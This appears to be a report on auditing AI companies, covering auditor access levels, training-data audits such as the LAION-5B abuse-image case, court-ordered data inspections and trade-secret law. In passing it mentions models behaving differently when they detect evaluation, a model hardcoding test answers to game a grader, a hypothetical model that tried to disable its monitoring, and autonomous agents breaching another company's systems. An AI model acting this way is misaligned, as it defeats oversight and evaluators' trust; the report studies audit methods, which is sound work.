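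New methods can quickly change how much a given form of access is worth to an auditor. For example, access to log-probabilities can help an auditor check whether a company has altered a model since the last audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", requested one token in reply and compared the average log-probabilities before and after a possible change. They tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models and reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two methods that used only text. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probabilities, compared with $332 and $146 for the text-only methods.

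That argument for grey-box access weakened in February 2026, when *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that matched the best grey-box methods using output tokens alone, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. The method searches for prompts where two or more tokens tie for most likely, so that a small change in the model visibly shifts which one it produces. A rule written in December 2025 that required log-probabilities to detect model changes would have been out of date within months.

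### Black-box access as the minimum

Even if requirements vary this much, a general rule can still set a minimum, which Cen and Alur put at black-box access to the trained model. They compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" of the model (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. The first three can reveal warning signs. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice. But the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models, so an auditor has to test the trained model to establish how a particular system behaves.

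Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model. It exposes few secrets, and auditors can use the same test on many systems because the test does not depend on their design. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur do not say that black-box access is always enough, since it does not show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits.

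One of Cen and Alur's supporting arguments is that the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That argument now looks weaker, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. Cen's later work with Goyal and Ho demonstrates that a developer can also undermine the guarantee by substituting answers. Cen and Alur did list manipulation as an open problem.

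To decide how much more an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) measure how far a system f exceeds a legal limit, so that f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

- Presumption of compliance, H₀: g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor must produce evidence of a violation, so the company gains by sharing as little as possible.
- Presumption of non-compliance, H₀: g(f) > 0. The company must supply enough evidence to overturn the presumption, so it gains by opening up.

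Suppose the law permits a fairness gap of 0.05 and an auditor with 400 queries estimates the gap at 0.08. The margin of error could be as large as 0.10, so the evidence proves neither a violation nor compliance. The company passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes a violation. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" results without specifying which presumption applies. This is a defect because a significance test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. If the law presumes compliance, an audit of a perfectly fair tool cannot produce the significant result the law requires.

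### Levels of assurance

Most questions about AI companies require broader judgement than checking one number against a legal limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for these judgements. The levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence others can place in an auditor's conclusion, given the evidence behind it. They are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe the access an evaluator receives.

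| Level | Duration | Main evidence | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, logits, chain of thought, some documents, the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; secret training runs |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
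| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

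Brundage and colleagues want all developers of the most capable AI systems to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced of them to move up to AAL-2 soon. They considered the two highest levels technically infeasible as of January 2026. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

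The levels differ largely in how well they protect against judging a whole system by the part that was tested. An auditor may test one configuration of a model while customers use another, so at AAL-2 auditors would check statistically that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. This is difficult. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, whose weights have less numerical precision and so cost less to run. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log-probabilities allow a firmer check where a provider offers them.

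The assurance levels come from expert judgement and from comparisons with fields such as financial auditing and arms control. Nobody has yet measured how often an AAL-2 audit would catch negligence. The levels also combine access with time, documents and authority. This suits broad claims about a company, where the main danger is what the auditors never saw, but it can suit narrow questions poorly. Queries alone can settle a claim about average outcomes, and a lie detector may remain unreliable even with access to every layer of the model.

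Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, when a company withholds access without a good reason. Like Cen and Alur's presumption of non-compliance, this would make secrecy count against the company.

### Which question needs which access

The table gives the least access a capable auditor would need to reach a defensible answer. The matches are inferences from these works, not an agreed standard.

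| Audit question | Least access that could answer it | Main weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box queries, in the thousands for a precise answer | Requires realistic inputs and honest outputs | Goyal and colleagues; Cen and Alur |
| Can the model help with a dangerous task? | Black-box access to a version without safety training | A failure to find the ability is weak evidence that it is absent; fine-tuning strengthens it | Charnock and colleagues |
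| Has the company changed the model since the audit? | Repeated black-box queries | Suitable prompts are easy to find for most services, but not all | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Are customers using the model that the auditors tested? | Log-probabilities and a trusted copy for comparison | The company may treat auditors' queries differently; secure hardware could give stronger proof | Cai and colleagues |
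| Did the company report the model's real answers? | Logits if the company is careless, activations if it is careful | The company might forge activations as well | Goyal and colleagues |
| Is this reply a lie? | Activations from one layer near the output | Unreliable for kinds of lie missing from the training examples | Goyal and colleagues |
| What did training reward, and why did the developers choose that? | Records of the training procedure and of internal decisions | Does not establish how the finished model behaves | Cen and Alur |
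| Did staff follow the company's safety policy? | Decision records and staff interviews, as at AAL-2 | Misses problems outside the sample | Brundage and colleagues |
| Did the company hide a large training run? | Full computing records and continuous monitoring, as at AAL-3 | Small hidden runs would require AAL-4 | Brundage and colleagues |

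## What can auditors learn from training data?

The winning teams in the auditing game had samples of training data that described the planted flaw. Real datasets are unlikely to describe a model's flaws, but they contain other things an auditor would want to find, some of which are hard to detect from the model's answers.

The most obvious problems an auditor can find in training data are illegal images, private records and works that the developer had no licence to copy. Casper and colleagues also list poisoned examples, which an attacker puts on the web so that developers will collect them and train a flaw into their models. An auditor can also count how often different languages, groups or opinions appear. If the people who produced a developer's training examples came from an unrepresentative group, that suggests particular biases to test for.

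Training on a test's questions inflates a model's score on that test. The usual check is to search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Suppose 400 of a test's 1,000 questions turn up in the training text, and the model answers 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its overall score of 72% then probably overstates its ability, and 60% is a better estimate, unless the 400 questions were also easier. The search will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

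### Corpus, fine-tuning data, environments and logs

"Training data" covers several kinds of record, and an auditor may receive one without the others. The raw corpus is the huge collection of text or images, mostly from the web, that a developer uses in the first and longest stage of training. Fine-tuning data is much smaller. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the combination of task, tools and grader an environment. Logs record what the model did during training or with users.

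| Record | What an auditor can look for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | Illegal or private material, copyrighted works, test questions, poisoned pages | How much the model learned from any one item |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples of bad behaviour, narrow or biased choice of examples | Whether the behaviour carries over to other situations |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Graders that reward cheating | Whether the model found the loophole |
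| Logs | Cheating that earned a reward, text copied into answers | Anything the company did not record or has deleted |

Suppose a training environment's task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs five fixed tests. A model that writes the five expected answers into its code gets full marks. An auditor can find this loophole by reading the grader and can learn from the training logs how often the model used it. Even full access to the raw corpus would not provide either piece of information.

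### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known dataset audit required no permission because the dataset, LAION-5B, was public. It was a list of about 5.8 billion image links with captions that the nonprofit LAION had compiled from a web crawl. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had noticed keywords in the captions told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that the dataset might contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

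*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how investigators searched the dataset for abuse images without looking at them. They relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file, and compared them with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA also matches similar versions of a picture. The investigators then used nearest-neighbour searches to find the images most similar to a confirmed match, and classifiers to estimate whether an image was explicit. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 PhotoDNA matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where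 it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The news site 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. The investigators had examined over 32 million entries, and The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the total was thought to be a significant undercount.

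LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the images with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION did not have to open any of the links, because it had already computed hashes of the dataset's images in early 2023 to defend against poisoning.

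LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound because many of them were probably dead. That bound applies only to files on the lists it checked. LAION matched exact hashes, so it would have missed resized copies, and the lists don't include images that nobody has reported.

LAION argues that openness is the safest approach because anyone can inspect the data, and the episode largely supports this. An outsider followed up a hunch from the captions, other organisations checked the result, and LAION could repeat the search with more hashes. But because the data was open, other people already had copies of the links. LAION also complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. To help others clean their copies, LAION removed about 65 million suspicious entries along with the known links, so that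 comparing the old and new versions does not reveal which links were illegal.

The audit showed that the images were in the dataset but could not determine how much they contributed to what Stable Diffusion could generate.

### Guessing what a closed dataset contains

When a dataset is closed, outsiders depend on what its owner reports. In 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected child sex abuse images in data it had gathered for training. It removed them and reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from, and an official at the centre called them "inactionable". Amazon replied that it did not have this information, and that many of the reports were false alarms because it had set its scanner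 to flag too much rather than too little.

For months, news coverage wrongly presented a surge in AI-related reports as a surge in AI-generated abuse images, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports in the first half of 2025, at least 78% of the total, and none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image.

Outsiders can also try to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. Researchers call this membership inference. The simplest test measures the model's average loss on a text x of n tokens:

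L(x) = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Training reduces the loss on the texts in the dataset, so an unusually low loss L(x) on a text x suggests that x was in the training data. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult, because a model will predict a standard legal notice well even if it wasn't trained on that copy, and may predict an experimental poem badly even after training on it. The right comparison would be with the same model trained without x, but an outsider does not have that model, and often nobody does.

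Auditors therefore compare the text they are testing with texts that cannot have been in the training data, such as articles published after training ended. These differ from older articles in subject and vocabulary, so a test can appear to detect training data when it is only distinguishing new articles from old ones. Even with perfect comparison texts, a model trained on an article only once among trillions of tokens may retain very little trace of it. The model may also have learned the article's words from other websites that quoted it at length, without its developer ever collecting the original.

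A publisher can prepare in advance a valid test of whether a model was trained on its website. Suppose it generates 1,000 random strings in the same way, publishes one chosen at random on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model was not trained on the published string, the probability that it has its lowest loss on that string is 1 in 1,000. The test cannot help with works already published without a string, and a developer might filter such strings out. It also requires log-probabilities.

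If a model reproduces several paragraphs of an obscure article, it has almost certainly trained on some copy of it. Failure to reproduce the article doesn't rule out training on it, particularly if the developer has added a filter to block copied text.

### Inspection under court order

Copyright lawsuits avoid this guesswork because a court can order a company to show its data to the other side. In September 2024 OpenAI agreed on terms for inspecting its training data with a group of authors suing it in California. *OpenAI has to open training data* (Advanced Television, 2024) reports that the authors' lawyers and experts could examine the datasets at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no network connection, and could take notes but not copy the data.

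Bartz v. Anthropic's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) sets out a similar arrangement in more detail. Authors suing Anthropic agreed the following terms with the company:

- **Who may look.** Only people whom the court's protective order allows to see highly confidential material, chiefly lawyers and experts. They sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic receives their names three days before their first visit. They show photo identification and sign a log each day.
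- **The room.** The computer has no internet access, and visitors leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- **Searching.** The computer has standard Python software and a directory of the training data. Visitors can ask for other tools if they supply them five days ahead and pay for them.
- **Taking material away.** Visitors save the excerpts they need for court papers in a special folder, with the exact location of each. Anthropic has five business days to supply them or object, and the court settles any dispute that remains.

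Anthropic's lawyers are not supposed to read the visitors' notes. An AI evaluator would want the same protection for its test plans.

These terms cover leaks thoroughly but rely much more on goodwill to make the search work. In the case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the search went badly. The fullest account is the publishers' July 2026 motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). It gives only their side, and OpenAI disputes it.

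At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching its datasets efficiently. The court therefore had the publishers search them in a secure room in San Francisco. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI shut down searches in progress and refused to install some of the publishers' software. In November, its engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes this as an accident that forced the publishers to redo weeks of work. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run for them.

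The publishers now say that OpenAI could search the data all along. After questioning an OpenAI witness for a second time in April 2026, they alleged that the company had already built and used tools to find their articles in its training data, as part of an effort called Project Giraffe. If this is true, the publishers spent months in a locked room trying to repeat work that OpenAI had already done.

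In the same dispute, the publishers had fought for months to obtain 78 million ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs. In May OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers say that OpenAI either did not realise this or concealed it. Either way, they had access to the evidence for a year without knowing it, so a reliable inventory of the data may matter as much to an auditor as permission to inspect it.

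Auditors also cannot inspect data that a company has deleted, though the company's internal messages may offer some evidence about it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) describes an order for OpenAI to hand over internal messages about material it had obtained from Library Genesis, an unauthorised online library, and later deleted.

OpenAI answered the motion in August 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company accused the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars handing over evidence. Large parts of the witness's testimony are blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right.

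The publishers could turn to a judge. By their count, there were at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences before they requested penalties. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has none of these remedies, and usually has weeks rather than years. It would need to settle in advance which tools it can install, who may interrupt a search and who keeps a backup of the results.

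### Personal data

Auditors can use chat logs to check whether a model copies articles into its answers to real users, but the logs also contain whatever those users typed. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. This would have exposed fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search.

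The court rejected the proposal. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein considered users' privacy adequately protected by the limit on the number of logs, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order.

OpenAI had meanwhile delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over a thousand per conversation. It had used an AI redaction tool and added extra layers of its own. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before evidence gathering ended. The News Plaintiffs complain that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search it.

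Redacting personal information often makes training data harder to search, because the details that identify a person are often the ones that make a record searchable. The problem is worse for an auditor checking whether a corpus contains private information, since redaction would remove what the auditor is looking for. Hash matching avoids this problem when someone already has a list of forbidden items, but no such list exists for most private information. When Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children, someone had to inspect the pictures, and only some contained such details. LAION removed all the links that matched its dataset, whether or not the pictures contained such details.

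Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to show to auditors directly, so fewer people would see it. But auditors would be wise to test such a system on records whose contents they already know, given OpenAI's experience with automated redaction.

### What the public can read

People who cannot inspect the training data directly have to rely on summaries. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a compulsory template in July 2025. Providers have to describe their public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

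The template lets providers withhold a lot of detail to protect trade secrets. They give the size of their data only in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. They say much less about licensed data than about scraped data, for which they list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large newspaper could therefore learn that a company had scraped its website, but not which articles it took or how often the model trained on them. A list of domains would also not have revealed 1,008 abuse images among 5.8 billion links.

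The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but under the Act as adopted, providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. California has its own disclosure law, which the AI company xAI has challenged in court. Neither law gives the public a right to inspect the data, although the AI Act lets notified bodies examine the datasets behind some high-risk systems.

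The summaries are most useful to an auditor when they name a public dataset, because the auditor can then download and search it, as Thiel did.

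## What does trade-secret law protect?

The EU's template for training-data summaries lets developers leave out details to protect trade secrets. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no such exception, which is one reason xAI is challenging it in court. To judge trade-secret claims, it helps to know what makes information a trade secret and whom a company can tell without losing protection.

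### The legal tests

EU and US law use much the same three tests. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), which member states put into effect through their own laws, a trade secret is information that meets all of these conditions:

- **Secrecy.** People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- **Commercial value.** The information is valuable because it is secret.
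- **Reasonable steps.** Its holder has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade-secret owners sue in federal court. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information of any kind that the owner took "reasonable measures" to protect and that has "independent economic value" because others do not know it. The protective measures need not be perfect. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, specifies that the people who do not know the information must be people who could profit from disclosing or using it.

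Trade-secret law forbids getting or using a secret improperly, for example through theft or a breach of confidence. xAI sued OpenAI over information allegedly taken by former employees, but a federal judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not let its owner stop a rival who arrives at the same invention independently. The directive also allows people to reverse-engineer a product they have lawfully acquired, unless they have agreed by contract not to.

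### Which parts of a model qualify

Specific instructions make stronger trade secrets than general descriptions because a rival can copy them directly. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, compares such instructions to the recipe for a food product. The table uses this distinction and the three tests to rate what an auditor might ask to see. The ratings are inferences, since courts have ruled on few claims of this kind.

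| Information | For the claim | Against the claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very costly to produce; anyone with a copy can run the model | None, unless the company has released them | Very strong |
| Training recipe | Exact settings and records of failed attempts save rivals much trial and error | Researchers have published many of the general methods | Strong for the details |
| Data mixture | Exact proportions and filtering rules are hard to discover | Many developers use the same public sources | Strong for the details, weak for a list of broad categories |
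| Architecture | Unpublished changes may make a model cheaper or better | The basic designs are public, and queries can reveal some features | Moderate |
| Compute figures | A detailed breakdown shows where a company is investing | Outsiders can often estimate the total | Moderate for a breakdown, weak for a rough total |
| Internal test results | May reveal unreleased abilities or which methods work | Many safety findings would not help a rival build anything | Varies; often weak for safety failures |

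Internal test results are the hardest to classify, and auditors often need them most. Suppose a company finds that its model helps with a cyberattack it is supposed to refuse in 8% of test attempts. The company might lose customers if it published the figure, but a rival could not use it to build a better model. Under the US test, the company would have to explain what a competitor could gain from knowing the figure. The EU directive may protect more, because its preamble says information can have commercial value if disclosure would harm its holder's "business or financial interests". A company could try to stretch that wording to cover embarrassment, but the preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a court might well decide that a company has no such interest in hiding a danger from customers.

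The estimate of research speed-up that Anthropic removed from METR's report has a stronger claim to trade-secret protection, because it could help a competitor decide how much to invest in automating its own research. The strength of that claim depends on how detailed the removed passages are, since a single overall figure would reveal less than an account of which methods produced the gains.

Some information is dangerous to publish but is not a trade secret, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. The reason for keeping the prompt secret is the harm it could do, which would remain even if every competitor knew it.

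### Telling an auditor is different from publishing

A company does not normally lose a trade secret by telling someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. If it did, few trade secrets could exist, because companies have to share them with employees, suppliers and lawyers. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their rights to a trade secret when they disclose it to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information", or otherwise make it public. An auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement has that obligation. Anthropic could therefore agree to let experts for the writers suing it read its training data in a locked room without giving up its claim that the data was secret.

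Publishing a trade secret usually ends its protection permanently. Rivals who read a training recipe in a public report are free to use it. If an auditor leaks the recipe, the company can sue the auditor for damages, but a court cannot make the information secret again.

Companies have reason to be cautious even when the law protects their secrets. If 20 people see a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. This is a good reason to admit fewer auditors, vet them carefully and use technical barriers to copying, but not to exclude auditors altogether.

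Most refusals also depend less on trade-secret law than companies' appeals to it might suggest. Unless another law requires access, a company can turn away an auditor even if it has no trade secrets. If it admits the auditor, it can use a contract to restrict information that would fail all three tests. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. That covers much more than trade secrets, since most facts about a company are non-public and many have no value to a competitor.

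### Disclosures that the law allows

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities. Obtaining or disclosing a secret is also lawful under the directive whenever the law requires or permits it, as in audits required by statute. The auditor must still respect any duty of confidentiality, such as the one in the AI Act's confidentiality article. An evaluator whom a company invites voluntarily gets little protection from this exception and has to rely on the company's consent.

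The directive also protects whistleblowers who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest. Courts can excuse people who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met these conditions. Another exception covers freedom of expression, including investigative journalism and the protection of journalists' sources.

US federal law is narrower. The text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives individuals immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. The immunity also covers including the secret in a court document filed under seal. The same section has no general public-interest exception and gives no immunity for disclosure to the press.

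Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company released a model it knew had tried to disable its monitoring. In the EU, the evaluator could argue that the release was wrongdoing even if it was legal. In the US, the immunity would apply only if the evaluator suspected that the company had broken a law, and would not cover a warning to the public. The immunity also covers only liability under trade-secret law, so the company might still try to sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

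### When forced disclosure takes property

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. *Monsanto* established that this can apply to trade secrets. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data in order to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered rivals' applications and could disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

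| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing definite about confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke that promise |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data on stated terms | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply |

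Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not block the disclosure in advance, because it could seek compensation afterwards. Under the 1978 rules, the agency could disclose data about a pesticide's effects on health and the environment, but generally not the details of how a company manufactured it. Legislators could similarly distinguish between the results of an AI company's safety tests and its training recipe.

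A court can strike down a disclosure law even if companies had advance notice that their trade secrets might be published. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand in order of quantity. The tobacco companies had long kept these lists secret, and the court was not convinced that publishing them would benefit public health enough to justify destroying their value.

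A law that gave auditors confidential access would be easier to defend than either of these disclosure rules, because the information would stay secret. But the law would have to control how auditors and officials used what they learned. Monsanto objected both to the publication of its data and to the agency's use of that data to approve competitors' products.

### An independent decision in the EU

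In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered who should decide the dispute when a company says that explaining an automated decision would reveal its trade secrets. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but when the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation, the company cited trade secrecy.

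The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used their personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not qualify, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company can therefore often give a useful explanation without revealing its algorithm.

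If the company still believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Court also ruled that national law cannot decide in advance that trade secrets generally take priority.

The ruling protects people affected by automated decisions and does not entitle auditors to inspect a model, but its procedure could also work for audits. A company that wanted to withhold a document would have to show it to someone independent, who could check whether the trade-secret claim was justified.

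### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop generative AI systems available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, how large they are, how the developer cleaned them and whether they contain personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

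xAI sued on 29 December 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that it published a short summary the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would. It claimed that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak in breach of the First Amendment and was too vague to follow.

xAI makes two versions of its property claim. In the more ambitious one, it argues that California is simply appropriating its secrets. Hattingh knows of no company that has won such a claim over trade secrets. Under the more conventional version, a court would weigh the economic damage to xAI, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

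Hattingh doubts that a general summary would do much damage. For example, a company can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how. California's position is weakest on systems that companies released before the law existed, because they can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of the market. Even so, Hattingh thinks a developer should have expected some regulation in such a new industry.

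On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract. According to PPC Land, xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI also acknowledged in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

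xAI did somewhat better on free speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. The First Amendment may therefore be a bigger threat to AB 2013 than trade-secret law.

The March order is still the latest ruling. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not decided it ten days later, and that the duty to publish remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

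Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that the law does not require companies to hand over datasets or source code. The comparison does not settle the matter, because the Massachusetts cigarette case shows that a detailed enough ingredient list can be a trade secret.

The published summaries give little detail. OpenAI's, for example, names broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A rival would learn almost nothing from it, which weakens the claim that the law destroys trade secrets. An auditor would also learn very little. If California required enough detail to be useful in an audit, xAI's objection would be stronger.

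### Is the secrecy worth its cost?

The companies' best argument is that a developer may spend heavily on finding out which data improves a model, and would have less reason to do so if competitors could learn the answer for free. The EU directive rests on similar reasoning. Its preamble says that trade-secret theft deprives companies of the rewards of being first, and that small businesses rely on secrecy even more than large ones. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI complains that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to its development methods.

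National security gives companies another reason for secrecy. Stolen weights or training methods could help a hostile government build or use a powerful model, and nobody could take them back. Under US law, an individual who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary commercial theft.

Both arguments are strong against publishing weights or detailed recipes, but much weaker against confidential audits, where the main risk is a leak. Security can also be a reason for more scrutiny, because a government needs to know whether a company's model is dangerous and whether its weights are well protected.

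Critics reply that secrecy can hide harm. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers warn that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information and illegal material. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that joined the brief, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. It adds that without transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data. This is a good argument for inspection but a weaker one for AB 2013, because a general summary could leave outsiders still unable to tell. Publishing the full list of removed documents might help people trying to make such weapons.

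Critics also object that companies judge their own trade-secret claims. Outsiders can hardly dispute the value of information they have never seen, and a court usually considers it only if somebody sues. Bernal's order shows that a claim may look much weaker once a judge asks for specifics, although one early ruling is little evidence of how many claims are exaggerated. Companies can fairly reply that going to court can itself expose a secret. According to the directive's preamble, this fear often deters owners from suing. Judges can reduce the risk by examining the material in private.

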